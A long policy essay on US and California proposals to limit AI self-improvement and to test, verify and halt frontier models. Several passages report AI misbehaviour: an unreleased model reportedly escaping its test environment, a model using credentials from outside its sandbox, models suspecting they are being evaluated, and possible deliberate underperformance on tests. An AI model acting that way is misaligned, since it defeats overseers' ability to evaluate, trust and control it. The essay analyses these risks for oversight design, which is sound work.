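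The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" also gives companies a reason to improve a model in steps too small to count as significant. Ten successive improvements of 3% compound to about 34%. A law could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that completed a waiting period, instead of with the version just before it.

Anthropic's proposed 14-day restriction starts "after training", but engineers can put a partly trained model to work before training ends. Read literally, the rule would let that model help design its successor for weeks before the restriction began. The restriction should instead start once any version of a model becomes clearly more capable than the models already in use.

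If a developer released its model during the wait, a rival could use it to build a better one. A law that barred everyone from using the model this way would be hard to enforce, because developers often can't tell which customers are doing AI research.

The exemption for safety research is the hardest gap to close. Safety researchers need the newest model to find its flaws and to help with their work, and a law that kept it from them would do harm. But some research improves both safety and capability, such as a method for making a model follow long instructions reliably. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. Congress could define the exemption by how the results are used. Researchers could use the new model to test and fix existing models, but the company would have to keep the resulting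 code and data out of the next model until the wait ended.

### What companies have done on their own

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and make its weights harder to steal. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if the work isn't going well enough. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), it is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved.

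Outsiders can do little to check the delay, because only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic will decide when the work is good enough. The strongest evidence for the delay is the company's share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Tech Trenches quotes the prospectus as disclosing a delay of "more than a month". The prospectus also shows that Anthropic chose the delay weeks before presenting it as a step toward a speed limit.

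OpenAI has also slowed down at times. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost".

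Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that no company wants to slow down first because its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers every week it holds back. Anthropic's conduct fits this explanation, since Amodei wants 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted only 14 for his own company. A legal limit would remove much of the disadvantage of slowing down first, at least among American companies.

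### A cap on computing power for AI-run research

California may limit computing power instead of time. In November 2026 a state agency, working with the emergency services office and four outside experts, recommended that companies report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. Under the proposal, the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says the full set of recommendations is much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose. The recommendations are not yet law. Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, welcomed the report but left the cap out when he listed the parts he liked.

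A cap applies all the time, so a company couldn't avoid it by relying on older models or improving its models in small steps. It would also restrict a company that kept the same model but used a million copies of it for research, which a waiting period would permit once it ended.

A percentage cap would allow more AI-run research as a company grew. Under a 20% cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for AI-run research. If it tripled its chips, it could use 60,000. Better models would also get more research out of each chip. The government would have to keep lowering the percentage to hold the amount of research steady. A cap on the absolute amount of computing power used for this research would be better, although it too would need revising as models improved.

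Drafters would also have to decide which computing counts. AI agents doing research need computing both to run themselves and to run their experiments. If the cap covered only the agents, a few of them could direct most of a company's experiments without coming near it. If it also covered experiments directed by AI, the company could avoid it by naming an employee as the director of each one. Wiblin warns that the law has to define AI research so that companies can't avoid the cap by relabeling their work. Companies could also move the work elsewhere, for instance by having an affiliate buy access to the model as an ordinary customer and do the research. The law should therefore count an affiliate's computing as the company's own.

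### Limits on growth and required human oversight

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capability, according to Hashim and colleagues. In their November announcement, from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, the sponsors promised "strong government oversight and due process" but didn't mention self-improvement.

A growth limit is the most direct approach because it restricts the rate of progress itself and lets the company decide how to comply. It would apply to rapid progress from any cause, so a company would have to slow down even if the progress came from its human researchers rather than AI.

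If CAISI used pretraining loss as its measure and let it fall by 0.08 a year, OpenAI would use up its yearly allowance in about six months at its recent rate of 0.156 a year. It could then focus on the later stages of training, which pretraining loss doesn't capture. A broader set of tests would cover those stages, but the company might not know that a model exceeded the limit until after training it. It would then have a valuable model it wasn't allowed to use and a strong reason to make the model look weaker in tests.

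CAISI could instead limit inputs, such as the computing power in a training run or the number of AI agents doing research. A company knows these in advance, so it can't break the limit by accident. But like a compute threshold, a fixed input limit allows more progress as training methods improve.

OpenAI prefers thresholds to a limit on speed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman propose that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability levels. They would set the levels using perplexity (another way of expressing pretraining loss) and other tests. According to NDTV Profit, the criteria for passing the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Amodei's fifth principle would similarly use thresholds to block training or deployment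 unless safety has kept up.

Thresholds give a company a reason to do safety work, because completing the work lets it proceed. But they set no minimum time. If AI systems also did the safety research, a company might pass several thresholds within weeks, with few people understanding how.

Human oversight, which the SAFE AI Act would also require, can slow AI self-improvement because reviewers have limited time. If the law required two hours of expert review for every significant experiment, a company with 300 reviewers, each working six hours a day, could approve at most 900 experiments a day, however many its agents proposed. The company might get around this limit by bundling 100 experiments into one, or by having a model write the summary that the reviewer reads. For oversight to be "meaningful", reviewers would need to see the underlying proposal and results, have enough time to understand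 them, and be free to say no.

### Bans

Representative Ro Khanna (D-Calif.) has proposed the Human Control Over AI Act. According to *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026), it would prohibit recursive self-improvement and bar models from rewriting their own basic goals or the controls that contain them and shut them down. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. Khanna says he drew on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including METR, rather than on requests from AI executives.

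The part about shutdown controls is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector can often tell from a company's records whether a model changed those controls. The part about self-improvement could apply to every frontier developer or to none, depending on how the bill defines "self-improvement". The ban would be permanent if the agency never finished its rules, but an agency friendly to the industry could approve everything within a month.

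The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development "until a new, federal AI regulatory body is up and running" with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Casar said in a press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, that the bill would also immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans".

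The sponsors have described superintelligence in two ways that could lead to very different results. The press release refers to AI that "exceeds" human cognitive performance "across most domains". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, covers AI that can "match or exceed" it "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that developers can easily modify to do so. A model that equaled professionals at programming, mathematics, translation and law might be legal under the press release's description but illegal under the summary's, which could plausibly ban products already on sale.

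The pause would stop more than any of the other limits, because it covers large training runs whoever does the research. It would do less to stop companies from improving existing models with better software tools or by giving them longer to work on each problem. Researchers could also save up ideas during the pause and use them all when it ended, a problem known as overhang. A sensible pause would therefore end in stages, with a limit on how quickly companies could resume. Waiting periods can also produce an overhang, but a much smaller one.

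Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) reports that the bill is still in committee. The bill would let a new federal department order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative.

### Checking that a company has slowed down

All of these limits require the government to know what happens inside a company before it releases anything. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticizes that bill for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants developers to file confidential quarterly disclosures on the automation of AI research, based on "auditable metrics". Quarterly reports would suit a cap on computing power but would be too slow for Anthropic's 14-day wait, which could begin and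 end six times between reports.

To check compliance with a waiting period, an inspector could start with the logs of which model each computing job used. Suppose the developer used the new model for 10,000 jobs labeled as safety research during the wait, and 1% of them were really capability research. A random sample of 300 jobs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the mislabeled jobs. The inspector would still have to recognize it by reading the code and asking what the team did with the results.

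It would be simpler to keep the new model on separate computers that capability researchers can't access until the wait is over. The inspector could then check a list of who had access instead of judging the purpose of thousands of jobs. Anthropic already has restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Parekh, so this wouldn't require anything very new.

A company could falsify its logs or rent chips without reporting them. To detect this, inspectors could compare the logs with electricity use and with invoices from chipmakers and cloud companies. *We must pressure AI companies* (Mark Brakel, 2026), a statement for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, calls on governments to invest in hardware verification. Such verification could eventually let inspectors confirm what chips are doing without trusting their owner, which would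 matter most for an international agreement.

Inspectors who work inside the company can also learn things that no log contains, such as why a team chose a project. Amodei wrote in September that embedded evaluators could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them. But Mowshowitz (TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) thinks the companies are not giving evaluators all the access an employee has, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. A law should therefore list what inspectors must be able to see, including the job logs, the plans for the next model and the internal discussions of those plans.

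Employees may be the only people who know that a team has renamed its capability project. Whistleblower protection should cover anyone who reports a breach of the speed limit, even if the breach harmed nobody and did not make a catastrophe likely. It should also cover people who had good reason for concern but were wrong, because the line between safety and capability research is unclear.

### Whether the limits would start in time

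Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, according to Hashim and colleagues. If it became law on 3 January 2027, the first day of the new Congress, those provisions would take effect in July 2028. Under the assumptions in the table, a company with no waiting period could build nine generations of models in those 18 months if each took 60 days, or about 55 if each took 10 days.

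Several forecasts put full self-improvement before July 2028. Wiblin thinks it might start to become possible as soon as the summer of 2027. According to Rodriguez, one of Anthropic's co-founders thinks AI could be improving itself without people in 2027. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the point where AI autonomously builds the next generation might be "only 1–2 years away", as quoted by Lockwood. These are guesses and could easily be years too early. But a law against this danger makes little sense if it takes effect after the dates that worry its supporters most.

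California has a similar problem. A law passed there in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, Wiblin says. The legislature could make it take effect on signature, but only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed by a simple majority in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ended.

Congress could avoid most of the delay by starting the simplest duties first. A fixed waiting period and a requirement to keep logs don't depend on new scientific standards, so they could begin within weeks of enactment. CAISI could then take longer to work out limits on capability growth, which are much harder to get right.

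### Too little or too much

Many critics think slowing down isn't enough. Brakel wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. Casar responded to Amodei's essay by repeating his call to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". An OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, endorsed the ban in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

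Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI called the waiting periods in Amodei's plan "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, Common Dreams reports. He is right that waiting periods wouldn't stop acceleration, because companies could still make each generation a bigger improvement than the last. But they would limit how often companies could make those improvements, and regulators could lengthen the periods.

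Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project have a different objection. They argue that nobody can reliably predict a model's dangers, so approving models one at a time would let companies continue dangerous work with official approval. This is a strong argument against thresholds, which depend on someone judging whether the safeguards are good enough, but a weaker one against a fixed wait, which applies whether or not anyone has found a danger.

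Altman and Brockman take a position between the campaigners and those who oppose limits. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a well-behaved system could slip beyond human control. The limits would rise as safety measures improved. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and wants every frontier company to commit to the same. Tech Trenches notes that the post has no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

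Others think these proposals already go too far. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib questions the standard assumption that an AI able to improve itself would do so. He warns that focusing on unlikely dangers could hold back innovation, including work that would make AI safer, and distract people from more likely dangers. But companies are already directing their models to do AI research, and a speed limit would restrict what companies do whether or not the models would improve themselves unprompted. His argument therefore weakens some of the catastrophe scenarios more than it weakens the case for limits.

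Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei says nothing about how to keep regulators in check. He also thinks rules designed around companies that can afford large legal teams would let those companies shut out competitors. The worry about competition is reasonable for testing, audits and embedded evaluators, which cost a newcomer about as much as they cost Anthropic. A waiting period could have the opposite effect if it applied only to models that advance the frontier. The leaders would have to wait, while a company still catching up could use its newest model immediately.

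## Choosing who tests the models and by what standard

Someone has to check the biological safeguards, shutdown drills and waiting periods. Congress could give this job to the developer, a private firm or the government. The choice affects what the tester sees, when the test happens and whether a bad result changes anything.

### Five ways to check a developer

The table sets out the main designs, along with the American AI Security Act, a House bill from November that describes federal review in more detail than most. The bill would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

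| Design | Who pays | What the tester may see | When | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report (FRONTIER, all developers) | Developer | Whatever the developer has | At or before release | Nothing automatic; fines for knowingly false statements |
| Audit against the developer's own framework (FRONTIER, large) | Developer | All the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs | Yearly | Public summary; possible fines for breaking the framework |
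| Licensed verifier judging adequacy (FRONTIER, very large) | Developer | The same, with tighter limits on the developer's security rules | At least every six months | Recommended fixes; referral within 72 hours if a catastrophe is imminent |
| Government evaluators inside the company (SAFE) | Government employs the evaluators | The company's work from the inside | Before deployment, including internal use | Government may halt a dangerous model |
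| Approval before release (MONITOR) | – | – | Before release | No approval, so no release |
| NSA review (American AI Security Act) | Government | The model, its training, safety tests and deployment plans | 30 to 60 days before release | Release generally waits until the developer acts on the NSA's recommendations |

The Energy Department's tests under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would cover a system's training data and weights as well as its behavior, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

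The FRONTIER Act's verifiers, by contrast, don't control releases. Under the July House text, their reports can be six months apart, so a developer could release a model in March and learn in August that its safeguards were inadequate. The verifier must send an extra report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, and the Commerce Department can order an assessment at any time, but neither has to happen before customers get the model.

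A poor assessment also has little effect. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommended fixes, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill sets fines for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or answer on time, but not for leaving the problem unfixed. Unless a catastrophe was imminent, a developer could get the same poor assessment twice a year without being fined. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verifier model and supports the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to fix such problems early. Congress should add that power, because the verifier's role is otherwise mostly advisory.

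Evaluators who work inside a company can notice problems sooner. The evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit would get desks, access badges and company laptops, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NSA would assess powerful AI models under new national security legislation*. Anthropic and OpenAI could withdraw their offers to admit evaluators, whereas SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies by law. California might require something similar first. Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state's recommendations would put every major AI company under ongoing oversight by independent evaluators.

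### Compliance and adequacy

A compliance auditor checks whether a developer did what it said it would do. A verifier judging adequacy checks whether that was enough.

Suppose Alder, the invented developer with $60 million in revenue, publishes a framework in which it promises to ask each new model 50 questions from a virology textbook. If the model gets more than 45 right, Alder will add a filter for dangerous biology requests. The newest model gets 44 right, so Alder releases it without a filter. Alder would pass a compliance audit because it asked every question and followed its own rule, but it would fail an adequacy assessment because a textbook quiz is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone troubleshoot failed experiments.

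Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the two assessments to grading an essay. A professor can see at a glance whether a student answered the question, but judging the argument takes far longer. King considers it efficient that the FRONTIER Act requires the harder assessment only of very large developers. But the bill classifies developers partly by revenue, which doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous they are. Alder would therefore be exempt from the harder assessment, even though it would fail it.

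Compliance audits can also reward companies for promising little. If another company promised 20 demanding tests and completed 19, its auditor would have to report a deviation, while Alder would get a clean report. The other company's lawyers would probably advise it to promise less next year. The FRONTIER Act limits this problem by having the new Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks, but how much this helps depends on how demanding those requirements are.

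Compliance audits are still worth having because they can show that a company skipped a promised test or overruled its own safety staff, and an auditor needs much less scientific expertise to find this out. But audits shouldn't be the only check on a company whose models could cause a catastrophe.

### Weighing benefits against a catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act's adequacy standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", weighs a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk. For the most serious dangers, the result depends largely on an unknown probability.

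Suppose Birch, the largest of the invented developers, expects its new model to save 20,000 lives a year through better diagnosis and new drugs. Suppose also that an engineered pandemic would kill 10 million people. The benefits outweigh the risk only if the model adds less than 20,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 500, to the yearly chance of such a pandemic.

| Assessor's guess at the added yearly chance | Expected deaths a year | Result |
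|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | Pass |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 | Pass |
| 1 in 500 | 20,000 | Exactly balanced |
| 1 in 200 | 50,000 | Fail |
| 1 in 50 | 200,000 | Fail |

Two careful assessors could easily estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200, and neither could prove the other wrong. An uplift trial might show how much the model helps an attacker, but not how many people will attempt an attack. An assessor relying only on the track record would need about 1,500 years of combined use across comparable models without a catastrophe to be 95% sure that the yearly chance was below 1 in 500.

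The result also depends on which harms and benefits the assessor counts. If the worst case were human extinction, with about 8 billion deaths, the acceptable chance would fall to 1 in 400,000. The definition doesn't exclude economic benefits, so if a life is valued at $10 million, $100 billion of extra economic output could offset 10,000 expected deaths. I doubt many voters would accept that trade. The bill also doesn't specify whether Birch may count benefits that a rival's model already provides.

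The negligence question is whether an omitted precaution was worth its cost, and the answer depends much less on the guessed probability. Suppose a filter costs Birch $20 million a year and halves the risk of the pandemic. At $10 million per life, the filter is worth installing if it prevents at least two expected deaths a year, which it does whenever the yearly chance of the pandemic is above 1 in 2.5 million. The two assessors who disagreed by a factor of ten would both tell Birch to install it.

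Congress should require every precaution that is clearly worth its cost and keep the overall comparison as a final check. Verifiers should also have to state the range of probabilities they considered, so the government can see when a pass depends on an optimistic guess.

### Standards written by the government

Many campaigners want the government to set the standard. In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked for mandatory standards set by the government, "not AI companies". MeriTalk reports that Senator Cantwell's framework relies on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under the framework, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would confirm before a model's release that its developer had met the standards.

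The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act came closer to this approach. CAISI would have decided what level of risk was acceptable, working with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped develop the verifier model, describes this arrangement in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). The July text replaced the arrangement with the comparison of benefits and risks.

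King argues against writing today's technical standards into a statute because they would soon be out of date. He is right about statutes, but an agency can revise its standards without a new law. The agency would normally have to publish each proposed change, take comments and explain its decision. This process takes time, but makes it harder for companies to influence a standard in private.

A common standard would stop developers from choosing the verifier whose tests are easiest to pass. Under the FRONTIER Act, each verifier applying for a license proposes its own tests and methods, and gets one only if the Under Secretary finds them adequate. Developers choose which verifier to hire, and one verifier's tests could be much easier to pass than another's even if both were adequate.

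Hadfield objects to relying on government tests because adequate ones don't exist yet. Researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model but can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. This is true, but private verifiers have the same problem. Her stronger argument is that mandatory verification would bring money and talent into a field that now gets very little of either.

The government could start with standards for things inspectors can already measure, such as how quickly a developer can stop every copy of a model or how long experts need to break its safeguards. Verifiers could use their judgment on the rest until better tests exist. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that whoever defines the benchmarks decides in practice what counts as dangerous. It accepts that the agency will need help from the companies but wants the agency to publish its methods, have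 them independently validated and keep the final say.

### Too few testers

CAISI is the obvious agency to run federal tests, but it isn't ready to test every frontier model. Congress has never formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It also lost two prominent figures in mid-2026, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano.

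The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. The July FRONTIER Act gives most of the work to the new Under Secretary instead, with no comparable funding. Its only fees cover the cost of registering developers. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks even $100 million might not be enough, mainly because the government would be competing with AI companies for scarce experts and would need classified computing facilities. King, who likes the FRONTIER Act, also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI.

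Private testers are scarce too. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Hadfield says the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which rely on whatever access they can negotiate. King expects a market for verifiers to attract former AI company engineers and insurance experts.

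Building that market could take years. If the FRONTIER Act became law on 3 January 2027, the rules for licensing verifiers would be due on 2 July. Even if the first verifier got a license that day, existing very large developers would have until July 2028 to hire one, and the first assessment might not arrive until January 2029.

The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster to set up and easier to keep independent. Representative Josh Gottheimer (D-N.J.), who sponsors the American AI Security Act, says outside testers can't replace government reviews because they lack the necessary security clearances. These are good reasons to begin with government testing and use private specialists to support it. The workload is larger than the number of companies suggests, though, because each may have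 several models to test, including internal ones.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, warned in August that testing before release would become a "DMV for AI", with models waiting in a queue while China caught up (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). He has a point about queues. Suppose each review takes a team 30 days and the government has two teams. They could handle 24 evenly spaced models a year, but if four arrived together, two would wait 60 days for a result. Google's four Gemini 4 releases this autumn suggest that this could easily happen.

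Under OpenAI's blueprint, the public bears the risk when testing is delayed. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but couldn't block them. If it ran out of time, even because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. In the example with two teams and a 30-day limit, two of the four models would be released before anyone had finished reviewing them. The American AI Security Act also permits release if the government misses its deadline.

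A default like this gives companies a reason to submit several models at once, answer questions slowly and oppose a bigger budget for the tester. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes a time-limited extension instead. Congress could also pause the deadline while the developer owes the tester information. A late review could still end in automatic release if the model was no more capable than one the government had already cleared, but the release of a model with dangerous new abilities should wait until the review is finished.

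### Models that recognize tests

More testers won't help much if a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. This doesn't show that the suspicion made the model behave better, but testers have to allow for that possibility, which makes a pass mark much harder to interpret.

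Suppose a law lets a model pass if it misbehaves in no more than 1% of test runs. An assessor runs 1,000 tests. The model identifies 960 of them as likely tests and never misbehaves in those, but it misbehaves in four of the other 40. Its overall rate is 0.4%, so it passes. If it never identified real use as a likely test, it might misbehave 10% of the time, which is 25 times the measured rate.

The assessor could separately report the runs in which the model didn't suspect a test, but 40 runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Four failures in 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%. The assessor also can't be sure which runs belong in that group, because a model might suspect a test without writing it down.

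Anthropic's own results show how this could affect a decision. In a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside that environment in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in only 3.1%, according to Help Net Security. A 5% limit would have blocked Mythos 5 and cleared Mythos 5.2. The newer model may well be safer, but its outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict.

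A model that always suspects it is being tested might always behave well, but that would be reassuring only while the suspicion lasted. The model might lose it once its actions had consequences it could check.

A related problem is that a model could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge. Assessors can look for this by training a copy of the model to do as well as possible on the same kind of task. If the copy suddenly does much better, the original score may have been too low.

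The best remedy for both problems is evidence from ordinary work. Evaluators inside a company can compare records of what a model did on real projects with its test results. They can also add harmless tests to its normal tasks, where it is less likely to detect them. An auditor who visits once a year would find this much harder, which is a strong argument for SAFE's embedded evaluators. A law should treat a failed test as good evidence of danger, but it should never treat a model as safe solely because it passed.

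### When developers pay their testers

People often compare AI verifiers to financial auditors, who are also paid by the companies they check. The usual cautionary example is Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts while earning more from Enron for consulting than for auditing. Congress responded by banning auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, requiring the partner in charge to change every five years, and creating a board to inspect audit firms. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to independent directors.

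The FRONTIER Act includes some of these protections. A compliance auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The bill leaves most of the details for verifiers to the Under Secretary's rules, but an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a license. Verifiers must send each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for a more favorable one before the government sees it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how independent the verifiers were.

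Anthropic's draft bill similarly bans fees tied to the outcome, but evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, according to CNA.

The biggest remaining problem is that a developer can replace its verifier when the contract ends. Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from Birch and $20 million from one other developer. Neither fee depends on the result, but a harsh assessment could lead Birch to hire someone else, and the verifier would lose half its income. King thinks competition will reward good work because no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent. But a developer may also prefer one known for being lenient.

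The threat of losing its license should discourage a verifier from being too lenient, and the Under Secretary can revoke a license without waiting for a disaster. But if only two or three verifiers exist, revoking one license could leave some developers with nobody to assess them. Financial regulators face a similar problem because Arthur Andersen's collapse left only four firms large enough to audit most of the biggest companies.

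Verifiers would also face a far lower risk of legal liability than financial auditors do. The FRONTIER Act protects them from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because few firms would take the job if one mistake could make them liable for a pandemic. But this protection increases the importance of the Under Secretary's supervision and the rules about who hires and pays a verifier.

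The simplest solution is for developers to pay into a common fund and the government to assign the verifiers. Each could serve a fixed term of perhaps three years, during which the developer couldn't dismiss it. Representative Jayapal's proposed charter system would also separate payment from control. A federal authority funded by company fees would manage the testing, and high-risk models would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities, Broadband Breakfast reports.

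Government testers have conflicts of interest too. Many would come from AI companies and might hope to return, so they would need rules on when to step aside and how long to wait before going back. They also work for an administration that may favor some companies over others. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend its best models in June. Whatever the merits of those decisions, a company in that position could reasonably doubt that the government would judge its next model fairly. Publishing the tests in advance and requiring written reasons for each result would make unfair treatment easier to detect and challenge.

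## Blocking a model, penalties and the limits set by the courts

Testing a model achieves little unless someone can act on a bad result. The proposals differ on which officials have that power and what they must show before using it.

### Who could halt a model

| Proposal | Who decides | What they must show | How the company can fight it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk", at first only as a preliminary determination | Commerce Department hearing, then a federal court in Washington |
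| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | In front of the judge |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A covered incident has occurred | Request for reconsideration within 48 hours, while obeying |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | "Serious and immediate danger" | Sponsors promise due process |
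| MONITOR Act | Federal government, before release | Nothing; no approval means no release | – |
| Senate talks, autumn 2026 | Federal government | – | Right of appeal |

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for blocking a model. Under the July U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary first issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The Secretary can skip advance notice if the danger is too urgent. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model offline longer, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed.

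The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which can include a risk that exists now of a catastrophe that may be far off. A model with a 1-in-2,000 yearly chance of enabling a pandemic poses that risk today, even if the pandemic is unlikely to happen for centuries. A better test would be whether the harm could plausibly happen before an ordinary assessment was finished.

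The hearing is also a weak check. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, decides whether "adequate evidence" supports the Secretary's own order. No court can review a provisional order until a final one follows, unless the developer claims that the emergency power, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A developer's complaint that the Secretary is punishing it for criticizing the president may not qualify, so if the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a court might never hear the case.

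Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could suspend a model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Anthropic has an obvious interest in rules that make it hard to shut down. Outside evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.

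Involving a judge need not cause much delay, though. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, without waiting for the other side to respond. It is less clear how well a judge could evaluate evidence about virology or hacking overnight. Most would probably defer to the government at first, so the main benefit would be making officials put their evidence in writing.

### The June 2026 suspension

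The government has already halted two frontier models without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export order by letter. It required a license to give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, with civil and criminal penalties for disobeying. The order led Anthropic to take both models offline for everyone. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions.

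Lutnick relied on export-control law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for sending sensitive technology abroad. The department can impose that requirement on a single company immediately, without public rulemaking, by sending an "is informed" letter. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, identifies two provisions that Lutnick cited. One concerns military-intelligence users from listed countries such as Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

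It is doubtful that the law allows this. Under the rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" it. Fable users get answers but never see the model's weights or code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard essay argues in response that the rules exclude compiled software from this kind of export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

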